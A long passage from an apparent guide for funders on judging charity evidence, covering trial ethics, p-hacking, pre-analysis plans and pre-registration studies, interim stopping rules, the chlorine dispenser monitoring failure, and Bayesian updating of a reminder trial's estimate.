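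Withholding a programme from a control group is easiest to defend when the programme can't reach everyone. No Lean Season's branches could serve only a third to a half of their villages, so choosing villages by lottery didn't reduce the number of loans and was arguably fairer than letting officials choose. This defence fails if the charity has the money and staff to serve everyone and the benefit is well established, as it is for the malaria drug programme whose trial results GiveWell takes almost unchanged. In that case, the charity can still learn by comparing two versions of the programme, such as sending one reminder or two.

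Consent is a harder question, because people who know they are in a study of attendance may attend more, and asking thousands of patients for permission to text some of them could cost more than the texts. A university review board let Saccardo and colleagues run their vaccine trials without individual consent. That seems reasonable for a harmless reminder, but much less so for a loan for someone to travel to another part of the country to look for work.

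In January 2019 an overloaded truck fell onto a shelter where seasonal workers at a brick kiln were sleeping, killing 13 people. Five of them came from households in No Lean Season, and four of those five were boys aged 15 to 17, although the programme required migrants to be adults. Evidence Action had to find out whether its loans had led teenagers to migrate who would otherwise have stayed at home. It could check this because the trials had comparison groups. In the data from 2014, 2017 and 2018, it found no evidence that the loans had increased underage migration.

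## Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

Random assignment gives the reminder charity a fair comparison group, but the analyst still has many choices to make. A patient may turn up two days late, a phone number may be wrong, or a clinic may flood and lose a week of appointments. The analyst can reasonably handle each case in several ways, and each gives a slightly different estimate. An analyst who tries several and reports the most favourable will overstate the effect, even if she believes it was the best choice. Researchers call this p-hacking when it turns an unremarkable result into a statistically significant one, meaning one that a programme with no effect would produce less than 5% of the time.

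### How much choice can inflate a result

If the reminders really add only 2 points, a single outcome has a 20% chance of passing the 3.5-point stopping rule. If the analyst measures five independent outcomes with the same true effect and standard error and reports the best, the chance rises to 68%. The best of the five averages 4.1 points, about twice the true effect, which is an example of the optimizer's curse within a single trial.

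Significance tests have the same problem. If a programme does nothing and the analyst tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The chance of at least one false positive in the programme's favour is 40%. Both figures are lower when outcomes are related, as attendance and punctuality probably are, because false positives on related outcomes tend to occur together.

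The analyst can correct for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that each of the 20 outcomes must pass at 0.25%. But then the smallest significant gain in the reminder trial rises from 3.5 points to 5.4, and the chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points falls from about 80% to 40%. The analyst can avoid this loss by choosing one main outcome beforehand, testing it at 5%, and treating the others as secondary.

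### Two opposite stories from one trial

After Sierra Leone's civil war, a World Bank-funded project called GoBifo ("Move Forward") gave villages grants of $4,667 each, about $100 per household. It also set up village committees and required them to include women and young adults. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) compared villages randomly chosen for GoBifo with other villages on 334 outcomes, using a total of 236 villages.

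The project improved infrastructure and household finances by an average of 0.30 standard deviations across 39 outcomes. Across 155 outcomes on how villages governed themselves, the average gain was 0.03, with a 95% range from −0.01 to 0.07, so the project had little or no effect on village institutions.

The researchers then showed that they could have supported opposite conclusions by choosing different results from the same data. In GoBifo villages, people were 11 points less likely to say that everyone had an equal say over the use of a tarpaulin the researchers had donated, and 4 points less likely to have voted in local elections. Reported with four similar results, these would suggest that the project weakened institutions. But villages were also 14 points more likely to have someone take minutes at meetings, and people were 6 points more likely to belong to a women's group. Reported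 with five more results like these, they would suggest that the project strengthened institutions. Several of these results were significant only at the looser 10% level, but a researcher looking for a story could easily have justified using it.

Casey and her colleagues could not publish either story as their main finding, because they had grouped the outcomes by hypothesis before analysing the data. One of the nine hypotheses about institutions, that GoBifo increased participation in local government, had a p-value of 0.045. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the true effect is zero.) Nine independent tests of a project with no effect would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time. Correcting for the number of hypotheses raised the p-value to 0.32.

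This demonstration shows that selective reporting could have supported opposite conclusions, but not how often researchers report selectively. Publishing all 334 results would have exposed a selective account even without the plan, but the plan also stopped the researchers from moving an outcome from one hypothesis to another after seeing its result.

### Registry entries, analysis plans and registered reports

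Pre-registration means publicly recording a study's hypotheses and design before the results are known. Researchers use the word for commitments of very different strength.

A registry entry is a dated public record that a study exists, usually with its design and main outcomes. The record makes it harder for an unsuccessful study to disappear, and Maziarz notes that the law requires one for clinical trials. But an entry can be very short. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) points out that the American Economic Association's registry requires little detail and that only about half of researchers attach a pre-analysis plan.

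An analysis plan is a document, fixed in advance, that sets out in detail how the researchers will turn the data into results. Ideally, two analysts working independently could follow it and get the same number.

For a registered report, a journal reviews the introduction and methods before the study begins and, if it approves them, agrees to publish the article whatever the results. Binney (2025) calls this the strongest form of pre-registration. It removes the researchers' incentive to find something significant and the journal's temptation to reject studies that don't.

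A funder can review the plan before it pays for the trial, make public registration a condition of the first payment, and require the charity to publish the result even if the programme fails.

### A plan for the reminder trial

The charity's plan could fit on one page:

| Item | What the charity commits to | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Whether the clinic saw the patient on the date of their first appointment between 1 March and 31 August 2027, according to its register. Cancelled and postponed appointments count as missed. | Choosing the most flattering definition of attendance |
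| Sample | All 3,080 patients on the list, in the group to which chance assigned them, even if the reminder never arrived | Counting only patients who received a message |
| Exclusions | Patients collecting tuberculosis drugs, removed before assignment. If a clinic loses its register, the analyst drops all its patients from both groups. | Removing inconvenient cases later |
| Model | The difference in attendance between the two groups within each clinic, averaged across clinics in proportion to their patients | Trying different adjustments until one works |
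| Subgroups | One comparison, between patients who missed their previous appointment and those who kept it | Searching for a group in which the reminders worked |
| Secondary outcome | A visit to any clinic within eight weeks of the appointment | Presenting a secondary result as the main one |
| Interim look | One, after half of the patients' appointment dates have passed | Stopping on a lucky week |
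| Decision | The funder won't pay for full scale if the main outcome rises by less than 3.5 points, whatever the other results | Changing the goal after missing it |

The subgroup comparison deserves little weight. If half of the patients had missed their previous appointment, the difference in effect between the two halves would have a standard error of 3.6 points, twice that of the overall effect. Reminders could seem to work 6 points better in one half by chance alone.

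The statistician can find gaps in the plan by writing the analysis program before the trial starts and running it on last year's registers with made-up group assignments. If the program stops because a register has no column for postponed appointments, the charity can fix the definition before the choice could favour either group.

### Looking at the data before the trial ends

If a charity uses its registers to test a trial's accumulating data five times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as a result is significant at the 5% level, it will find an effect about 14% of the time even if the programme has none. This is lower than the 23% expected from five independent tests because each test includes the data from the previous ones. With ten tests the rate is about 19%, and it keeps rising with more.

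Researchers can plan interim looks with stricter thresholds, so that the overall chance of a false positive stays at 5%. A common method, named after the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, makes it very hard to stop early and leaves the final threshold almost unchanged. For the reminder trial with five looks, it gives:

| Share of patients analysed | Gain that would be significant in a single test (points) | Gain needed to stop under the plan (points) |
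|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.9 | 18.4 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| 60% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 80% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 3.7 |

A simpler method uses the same threshold of about 1.6% at every look. This makes it easier to stop early, but the gain at the final look has to be at least 4.3 points to meet the threshold.

Even a planned early stop tends to exaggerate the effect. If reminders truly add 5 points and the trial stops at 60%, the reported gain must be at least 6.1 points. Stopping early can also leave other questions unanswered. Researchers stopped PREVENT, an American trial of treatment for recurrent blood clots, because the treatment was working, but too few patients had died by then to show whether it saved lives.

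The charity's stopping rule shrinks the result towards a prior, so checking the data repeatedly does little harm if the prior is right. Because nobody can be sure that it is, the charity plans only one check, halfway through the trial, when the standard error is about 2.5 points. If the gain is below about 1.1 points, the charity stops, because the second half is too unlikely to change the decision to be worth its $0.1m cost. The charity expects to stop early about one time in seven.

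By the same calculation, the charity could go straight to full scale if the gain was above 4.9 points. But a gain that size would fall just short of significance even in a single test, so a health ministry that insists on significance would not accept it. The plan therefore lets the charity stop early only after a poor result, because stopping then can't create a false positive.

### Heart trials before and after registration

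In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on.

Researchers had registered all the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry, before publication, and none of the earlier ones. Registration required them to declare a main outcome, which seven of the 30 earlier articles hadn't specified. In 12 of the later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on another heart-related outcome. If they had been free to make those the main outcomes, they could have reported success in about half of the later trials, close to the rate before 2000.

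Every trial after the dividing line was registered and none before it was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to add benefit. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

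Kaplan and Irvin found less support for other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo was similar in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later treatments weren't compared with much stronger alternatives. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. Kaplan and Irvin conclude that they can't show that registration caused the drop. The 12 trials with other significant benefits show that researchers could often have chosen a favorable result to emphasize, but they don't show that the earlier researchers did this.

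### Registered reports in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% rate of supported hypotheses can't accurately represent psychology research. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would support their hypotheses at most 80% of the time. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce selective publication and false positives.

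The gap probably overstates the benefit, though. Researchers may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, or for repeating disputed findings, because the journal has promised to publish even a negative result. Researchers who expect a clear success need that promise less.

Parapsychology, the study of abilities such as telepathy, is an unusual comparison because most scientists think there is no effect to find. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared studies on a dedicated registry with unregistered ones published in journals over the same period. Results were significant in 16% of the registered studies and 46.6% of the others. If these abilities don't exist, nearly half of the unregistered results were false positives that selection and flexible analysis helped to produce. The 16% is still well above the 5% expected from chance alone, so registration probably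 didn't remove the whole problem. More sceptical researchers may also have been more willing to register.

### Plans work better than registration alone

Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before the trials ended, and 44 of those registrations included an analysis plan.

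One of their methods compares the number of results just above the significance threshold with the number just below it. In a narrow band around the threshold, results should fall on each side about equally often, so a pile-up just above it suggests p-hacking or selective publication. Registered trials showed about as large a pile-up as unregistered ones. Among registered trials, the share of results in this band that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower for trials with an analysis plan.

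A second method estimates how much more likely a significant result is to be published than an insignificant one:

| Trials | Significant results were more likely to be published by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Unregistered | 1.67 |
| Registered | 1.65 |
| Registered, with a plan | 1.38 |
| Registered, without a plan | 2.09 |

Vague entries could explain why registration alone seems to achieve so little. About a third of the results in articles on registered trials were for outcomes the researchers had not registered.

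The evidence for plans has several weaknesses. At the 10% significance threshold, trials with and without plans looked the same. At the 5% threshold, trials with a plan had a smaller pile-up than registered trials without one, but not a clearly smaller one than unregistered trials. Plans may therefore do less than they seem to, and the trials registered without a plan may be an unusually weak group. Careful researchers may also be more likely to write plans, so some of the difference may come from their care. Brodeur and colleagues did not include this comparison in their own analysis plan, and they call it exploratory. They also warn that plans might help less if journals made them compulsory, since reluctant researchers could write vague ones.

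None of these studies assigned analysis plans at random. Letting researchers choose their analysis freely is mathematically certain to inflate results, but it is uncertain how much of that inflation a typical plan removes. That depends on whether the plan is specific and whether anyone holds the researchers to it.

### How often researchers follow their plans

In *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, Clayson, Carbine and colleagues checked how closely studies of the brain's electrical activity followed their registered plans. Data from such studies can be processed in many ways. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, the team found 385 pre-registered studies and registered reports, of which 92 had led to published papers. Only 15 of the 92 (16%) fully followed their plans. On average, the published details matched 60% of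 the registered ones. The team's own study was a registered report, and the article lists where they departed from their plan.

Clayson doesn't think these researchers acted dishonestly. He suspects that busy people don't report small changes they expect to make no difference. The other 293 studies may be unfinished, or the results may have disappointed the researchers, and an outsider can't tell which. Emily Jones, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, suggests that researchers who don't write a full paper about a null result should at least add it to the registry entry.

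The problem also occurs outside brain research. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* describes a Dutch team's review of 459 pre-registered studies. More than half of the articles left out something the researchers had planned.

A public plan can help even if researchers don't follow it. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses an article on honesty pledges by Eyal Peer, Dan Ariely and two colleagues. The article's plans were on its website, so readers could see which analysis choices the plans didn't include.

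### A retraction over claims of pre-registration

In 2023 Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* unusually high success in repeating new findings from four laboratories. Earlier replication projects had found effects about half the original size. In an announcement titled *The reforms are working*, the Center for Open Science presented the paper as evidence that practices such as larger samples and pre-registration were effective. The Center promotes pre-registration, and its executive director, Brian Nosek, was a co-author of the paper.

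Two researchers, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, sent the journal a critique. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, writes that an investigation of more than seven months followed, and the journal retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the paper had wrongly described the analyses behind its main claim as pre-registered. The notice also cites "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

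The paper is no longer good evidence that pre-registration raises replication rates, although the notice doesn't list fabricated data among the concerns and the findings may well have replicated as reported. Some of the best-known advocates of pre-registration helped write it, and the journal's reviewers accepted the claim. A funder should therefore open the registered document before accepting that a reported analysis was pre-registered. For the reminder trial, someone other than the charity's analyst can compare the report with the one-page plan in an afternoon, before the funder decides.

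### Cost, vagueness and lost discoveries

Writing a good plan takes time, and Brodeur and colleagues note that this is hardest for researchers with few assistants. Economists often study many outcomes, and each requires decisions about measurement and missing data. But the charity has only one main outcome, and the statistician would have to write the analysis program anyway. The plan also costs far less than the error it prevents. In the example of five outcomes, choosing the best one raises the chance of spending $4m on a programme worth $2m by 48 percentage points, which adds almost $1m to the expected loss.

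A vague plan makes a study seem more credible than it should. Brodeur and colleagues contrast "health outcomes", which could cover almost anything, with a specific measure, the incidence of cardiac arrest. The American Economic Association's registry doesn't vet plans, so the funder has to. It can ask an analyst who doesn't know the charity to read the plan and describe exactly what she would calculate, and send the plan back if she has to guess.

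The most serious objection is that researchers who stick to a plan may miss what they didn't expect. Casey and her colleagues left business training out of their first survey because they didn't know that villages would spend grants on it. They later added a question about the training, along with a new hypothesis about political attitudes, and kept all the original hypotheses. They argue for allowing such changes if researchers are fully transparent and keep a record of what they specified and when.

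According to *Mapping Open Science*, most respondents to a survey in Imai and Toussaert's *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (2025) wanted all kinds of experiments to be pre-registered but disagreed about how detailed the plans should be. A slight majority accepted departures from a plan if researchers reported and justified them. Few studies follow their plans perfectly, and *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) offers a guide to reporting and justifying departures.

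If the clinics start accepting walk-in patients in May, the charity can publish a dated amendment to its plan before anyone has compared the two groups. If it wants to change the analysis after seeing the result, it can publish the new analysis next to the planned one, but the funder should base its decision on the planned one.

Pre-registration may not change how researchers think. A 2026 study by Blank and colleagues, quoted in a newsletter by Mark Rubin, was the first to test whether it protects researchers from hindsight bias, the tendency to feel afterwards that a result was predictable. They found no sign that it did, and suggest that hindsight bias may be less general than psychologists had assumed. The main benefit of a plan may therefore be that other people can check it.

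Unplanned findings can still be valuable. The loan-officer explanation for No Lean Season's failure came from looking at the data afterwards, and it would have been foolish to forbid that search in advance. If the reminders seem to work only for patients who missed their last appointment, the charity should publish that as a hypothesis and, if the stakes justify the cost, test it in a new trial of only those patients.

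## Checking delivery and use with independent data

If the reminder trial succeeds and the charity expands to every clinic, the trial's result will hold only while messages keep arriving and patients keep acting on them. At full scale there may be no comparison group to reveal a problem, so the funder relies on routine monitoring data, which show how many people a programme reaches and how many use what it offers. The charity usually collects these data itself, and its staff often want the numbers to be high.

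Evidence Action's chlorine dispensers show how inaccurate such a count can be. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Chlorine Dispensers for Safe Water in Kenya* cites a study in which chlorinating water cut child deaths by 25%. But a dispenser protects a family only if someone turns the valve each time they fetch water. If only a third as many people do this as the funder believes, each dollar does roughly a third as much good.

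### What Evidence Action counted

A dispenser is a tank of liquid chlorine beside a well or spring. One turn of the valve releases enough for a 20-litre can. Volunteer promoters refill the tank and encourage their neighbours to use it. In January 2022, GiveWell recommended a grant of up to $64.7m to keep about 27,000 dispensers running in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi and to add 24,000 more in Uganda and Malawi. In *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program*, GiveWell said it expected "high-quality" monitoring data from the grant.

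By the end of 2023, Evidence Action was running about 53,000 dispensers, slightly more than planned, and had spent 8% less than budgeted. Its monitoring found chlorine in the water of 56% of households, compared with the 55% GiveWell had projected.

Evidence Action's *DSW 2023 Routine Monitoring Report* (2024) explains how that percentage was measured. Each quarter, surveyors on its staff visited a random sample of water points. At each one, the surveyor asked the promoter to list the households that used it, picked four at random and asked each for a glass of drinking water. The surveyor added a chemical that turns pink if there is chlorine, then matched the shade by eye to a colour wheel. Evidence Action chose the number of water points to give each district a margin of error of 5 percentage points over a year. That sample size reduces chance error, but not the bias that would arise if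 promoters left out households less likely to use chlorine or surveyors saw pink too readily.

### How the estimate fell

GiveWell was also helping to pay for an unrelated study of whether chlorinated water reduces child deaths in Kenya, and some of the study's villages had Evidence Action's dispensers. In March 2024 the researchers and Evidence Action shared a comparison of the study's data with Evidence Action's monitoring data. In the villages that both covered, the number of people drinking chlorinated water implied by the study was only 33% of the number implied by the monitoring. The researchers collected the study's data from 2019 to 2021, much of it at the height of the pandemic, and the two sets of households only partly matched, so these differences could have explained the gap.

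Evidence Action therefore tested its own system in 69 Kenyan villages in late 2024. Its staff did their usual monitoring while outside surveyors tried to visit every household in the same villages. According to Evidence Action's *We're reducing our chlorine dispenser program in Kenya*, 11% more people had access to a dispenser than it had thought, but only about 24% of households with access used it, instead of 44%:

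1.11 × (24 ÷ 44) = 0.61

That is about 40% fewer users, or 566,000 people instead of 898,000. (In a 2026 podcast, a GiveWell officer put the gap at about 60%, which doesn't match these numbers.) Evidence Action decided to phase out 56% of its Kenyan dispensers. GiveWell had already decided in August 2024 not to renew its funding in Kenya, mainly because it now expected more good per dollar from its grants.

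That left Uganda and Malawi, where Evidence Action used the same monitoring method. In March and April 2025 GiveWell paid about $926,000 for a survey of 160 villages there, described in GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action*. The Development Innovation Lab, a research group at the University of Chicago, designed the survey, and Innovations for Poverty Action collected the data. In September 2025, while the survey was under way, GiveWell published its lookback, a review of what the grant had achieved, which included a provisional guess for the two countries.

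| Evidence | Place | People with treated water, compared with routine monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the child mortality study, March 2024 | Kenya | 67% fewer |
| Evidence Action's follow-up, early 2025 | Kenya | About 40% fewer |
| GiveWell's provisional guess, September 2025 | Uganda and Malawi | 25% fewer |
| Independent survey, results in late 2025 | Uganda and Malawi | About 70% fewer |

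The last result is from Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard*. The organisations that produced it had ties to the dispenser programme. Innovations for Poverty Action had incubated the programme, and Michael Kremer, whose research helped to launch it, works at the Development Innovation Lab. Any influence from these ties would probably have favoured the programme, which makes the unfavourable result more believable.

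GiveWell estimated that renewing the grant would do about twice as much good per dollar as its benchmark, below the threshold of eight times, and announced in early 2026 that it would not renew. Evidence Action is closing all 16,200 dispensers in Malawi over 24 months and keeping 55% of those in Uganda, so hundreds of thousands of people who use the dispensers will lose them. It calculates that preventing the loss of a year of healthy life costs $618 with the Ugandan dispensers it is keeping, within its limit of $690, and $1,061 with those in Malawi.

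### Why the monitoring erred upwards

In the routine monitoring, 66% of people said they used the dispenser, compared with about 30% in the independent survey. The routine samples missed people who didn't use the dispensers. A promoter is likely to think first of the neighbours who do, and a surveyor with a daily quota who found nobody at home may have gone next door instead of drawing another name. The surveyors recorded the selection on paper, so nobody could check afterwards whether they had visited the right households.

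The surveyors also worked alongside the programme's staff and wanted it to succeed, which could influence their readings because the test requires them to judge a faint colour. In the independent survey, about 40% of the positive readings were at 0.2 milligrams per litre, the palest pink on the wheel. Light and background also affect the reading, and the GiveWell officer who leads its water grants found that her red shirt reflected in the sample. When Evidence Action began to require a photograph of every test, the share of households recorded as having chlorine fell by 20 percentage points.

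Errors like these multiply, so four that each raise the count by a third would together triple it (1.33⁴ ≈ 3.2), even though each could look like ordinary imprecision. GiveWell says it found no fraud.

To check its surveyors' work, Evidence Action had supervisors phone 5 to 10% of the households and analysts examine GPS positions, interview times and any unusual results. These checks can show that a surveyor went to a house and asked the questions, but not that the house should have been in the sample or that the water was pink. Searching for unusual results also fails when most surveyors are biased in the same direction, because the biased results then look normal.

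Evidence Action and GiveWell describe the cause differently. Evidence Action says the main failure was structural, a monitoring system that wasn't independent enough. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a program director says GiveWell is fairly convinced that most of the gap came from staff not following the written procedure. Both can be true, since independent surveyors would have had less reason to deviate from it. But if GiveWell is right, a funder can't find the problem by reading the procedure. GiveWell had reviewed the procedure before making the grant, and Evidence Action had adopted GiveWell's suggestions.

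GiveWell's forecasts didn't expose the problem either. GiveWell had given a 70% chance that use in the new areas would be within 10% of use in the old ones, and it scored the forecast as correct. Evidence Action had measured both with the same method, so an error common to both could not affect the score. Someone outside the programme has to collect the data as well as score the forecast.

It is hard to say how common such errors are. Evidence Action has preliminary signs of a similar problem in its other African water programme, which used the same monitoring design. Tony Senanayake, who runs a charity that GiveWell has funded, suspects in *Impact requires implementation* that the case is "the tip of the iceberg", but says his evidence is anecdotal. Some independent checks confirm the original estimate. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, provinces received mosquito nets at different times,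 so GiveWell could use national health surveys to compare children born just before a distribution with those born just after. It had expected the nets to cut child deaths by about 25%, and the result was very close.

### Whether the 25% cut was reasonable

GiveWell called its 25% cut for Uganda and Malawi extremely rough. It had no direct evidence of a problem in either country, so it set the cut at about two thirds of the gap found in Kenya. In effect, it shrank the Kenyan result towards a prior of no error.

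That prior was hard to defend by September 2025. The three countries used the same lists, colour wheels and kind of surveyor, and GiveWell had no particular reason to think that Kenya was worse. A better central guess would have been the full 40%, with a wide range that included the 67% from the earlier comparison. The survey's designers had planned for a larger gap. When calculating the sample size, they assumed that 20% of households in dispenser villages had chlorine in their water. Combined with their other assumptions, this implies about 29% among households that used a dispenser's water point, roughly half the share in the routine monitoring.

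The choice made little difference to the decision. With the 25% cut, GiveWell put the grant at about five times its benchmark in both countries. Since the benefit is roughly proportional to the number of users, a 40% cut would have given four times and a 70% cut two. All of these were below the ten times that GiveWell then required, though it thought a renewal might score higher because the installation costs were already paid. GiveWell was also only weeks from having the survey results. The 25% placeholder did little harm, but a reader of the lookback could easily have mistaken it for a finding about Uganda and Malawi.

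### Whether a smaller first grant would have shown the problem sooner

In its lookback, GiveWell favours the smaller grant. It has also considered releasing money in stages, with each stage depending on, for example, whether the share of households with chlorine in their water is above a threshold.

With the same monitoring, the programme would have passed that test. The first figures from the new areas were 51% in Malawi and 54% in Uganda, not far below the 60% and 56% that GiveWell had assumed. Evidence Action had monitored smaller programmes in all three countries for years without finding the error. J-PAL's *Community chlorine dispensers for better health* noted that use had dropped over time in some places while Evidence Action continued to report rates above 50%. Someone could have followed up that discrepancy before 2022.

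A smaller grant would have limited the loss, though. Evidence Action finished installing the new dispensers in June 2023, nine months before the first comparison from Kenya. If GiveWell had held back half of them for a second stage in 2024, it would have had the warning from that comparison before paying for that half. To get the warning earlier, it would have needed an outside survey of the existing dispensers.

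### Setting up an independent check

The funder should first work out which numbers the case depends on. GiveWell's estimate for the dispensers multiplies the number of people at each water point, the share who use chlorine, the effect of chlorine on deaths and the local death rate, then divides by the cost. An error in any of those four inputs changes the result in proportion. The share of people using the dispensers was the hardest number to measure, and it was wrong even though the number of dispensers, the easiest to count, was right.

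The funder can do the same for the reminders. Suppose that two thirds of patients received their messages during the trial, that the charity now expects a gain of 6 points at full scale, and that the programme still breaks even at 4 points.

| Number | Charity's source | Independent source | Result that would make the programme a bad buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who receive a reminder | Its log of messages sent | Phone companies' delivery records, and calls to 400 patients drawn from clinics' booking lists | Below 44% |
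| Gain in attendance | Registers that clinic staff fill in | Unannounced headcounts at a sample of clinics | More than a third of the recorded gain is false |
| Cost | Its own accounts | An accountant whom the funder hires | Above $6m |

The callers should draw names from the booking lists rather than the message log, because the log leaves out patients whom the charity never tried to reach. With 400 answers, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Even at $20 a call, the survey costs $8,000, or 0.2% of the $4m programme.

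The funder should choose and pay the surveyors, who should draw up their own list of people. Where possible, they should also repeat the charity's usual monitoring in the same places at the same time, as in Uganda and Malawi. If the charity's results differ from a full census, but outsiders who follow its procedure match the census, the procedure is sound and the charity's staff are not following it. The funder can then have outsiders use this procedure, which is cheaper than a census. Outsiders can also misread a colour wheel, so some of the surveyors in Uganda and Malawi carried digital meters as well, which cost $690 each, compared with about $91 for a colour wheel.

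Routine monitoring by the charity is still useful because it is frequent and lets staff fix problems quickly. In the independent survey, about 30% of the dispensers had no chlorine, a problem a charity needs to discover within days. Mark Walsh, a GiveWell researcher who replied to Senanayake, suggests leaving this work to charities and having outsiders verify the numbers GiveWell uses to make decisions. A reasonable schedule is one independent check before the first large expansion, another during the expansion's first year, and one about six months before each renewal. Entering a new region or changing the monitoring method calls for an additional check.

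Operational records can provide a cheap check in between. A Ugandan dispenser serves about 260 people, or 52 households of five. If 56% of those households treat five cans a day with 3 ml of chlorine each, the dispenser should use about 13 litres a month. If a third as many do, it should use about 4 litres. Spills and double doses would blur the comparison, but a funder with the delivery records could probably still detect a difference that large.

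### What a check costs and what it protects

The survey in Uganda and Malawi cost 1.4% as much as the grant. GiveWell could have commissioned one in 2022, before paying about $29m to install the new dispensers and run them for four years. If only a third as many people used them as it believed, about two thirds of that money's value, or $19m, would be lost compared with a grant that performed as expected. The check would therefore have been worth buying if GiveWell had seen even a 5% chance of such a large error:

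$0.926m ÷ $19.3m ≈ 0.05

This assumes that GiveWell would have acted on a bad result and had something equally good to fund instead, and it leaves out the harm of delay to people who would have used the dispensers. A smaller survey would also have been enough to detect the gap, which was more than 35 points. The planned margin of error was about 4 points, and a quarter of the sample would have raised it only to about 8.

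GiveWell's chief executive says it was a mistake for GiveWell not to pay for an early check, and that a main reason was staff time, since each survey is another grant to design and supervise. GiveWell has since made 14 grants for independent monitoring. GiveWell's *Safe Water Projects* describes new pilots with 12 organisations, each of which has to work with an outside survey firm before and after its pilot. GiveWell hasn't yet published results from these surveys.

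A $926,000 survey makes no sense for a $500,000 grant. For a grant that size, the funder can use phone calls, photographs and delivery records, and save the full survey until it is considering a grant of millions. In *Global health charity founders on GiveWell, Evidence Action*, an anonymised discussion that included several of GiveWell's grantees, one founder complains that some survey firms charge far more than their work is worth. Another points out that charities compete on cost per person, so one that pays for independent monitoring looks worse than a rival that doesn't. The funder can avoid this by paying for the monitoring and leaving it out of the costs it compares.

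## Revising the estimate when results arrive

Suppose the reminder trial finishes on time in October 2027 and finds a gain of 2 points, with a standard error of 1.8. After shrinking the pilot's 10 points, the charity had believed in a gain of 4.9 with a standard deviation (SD) of 2.4. That belief is now its prior, and it applies the shrinkage formula again, giving the trial the weight of 0.64 that it worked out for the stopping rule:

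new estimate = 4.9 + 0.64 × (2 − 4.9) = 3.0

new SD = 2.4 × √(1 − 0.64) = 1.4

The break-even effect of 4 points is now 0.67 standard deviations above the estimate, so there is about a 25% chance that reminders are worth their cost. At full scale the charity would expect to lose about $1m.

The charity would get the same answer by going back to its original prior and adding both results at once. The average of similar programmes then gets 23% of the weight, the pilot 13% and the trial 64%:

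0.23 × 2 + 0.13 × 10 + 0.64 × 2 = 3.0

Each piece of evidence counts once, and the order in which it arrives doesn't matter. Results should be weighted by the inverse square of their standard errors, which gives the trial's result of 2 about five times the weight of the pilot's 10. A supporter might prefer to go ahead based on the simple average, 6, but that gives the pilot too much weight. A sceptic might prefer to use the trial alone, which gives 2.0, but the charity should do that only if it has found something wrong with the pilot.

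The trial also settles most of the argument about the prior:

| Average of similar programmes | SD of their true effects | Estimate after the pilot | Estimate after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| no prior | – | 10 | 3.3 |

The people whose estimates appear in these rows disagreed after the pilot about whether to fund the programme, but after the trial they all estimated the effect to be below 4.

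### When a result is too surprising

A result of 2 is disappointing but not strange. The charity had forecast a trial result of 4.9 with a standard deviation of 3, which gives about a one in six chance of 2 or less. The same forecast gives about a 1 in 7,000 chance of a loss of 6 points or more, so if that happened, it would be far more likely that someone had swapped the two groups' lists.

The charity can include that possibility in the calculation. For example, before the trial it might put a 5% chance on a serious fault that makes the result useless, and expect results from a faulty trial to scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. A result of −6 is then about 180 times as likely from a faulty trial as from a sound one, so the chance of a fault rises from 5% to 90%. If the trial is faulty, the estimate stays at 4.9. The last column averages the two cases.

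| Trial result | Chance of a serious fault | Estimate if the trial is sound | Estimate allowing for a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 81% | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 2% | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| −2 | 18% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| −6 | 90% | −2.1 | 4.2 |

Oddly, a result of −6 lowers the estimate less than a result of −2. The charity should then look for a fault by comparing the group lists with the phone companies' delivery records and checking whether the two groups had similar attendance before the trial. If these checks find nothing and cut the prior chance of a fault to 0.5%, the estimate after a result of −6 drops from 4.2 to 1.2. The bell curve may also understate the chance of such a large loss, since few people are really 99.99% sure that a trial won't find one.

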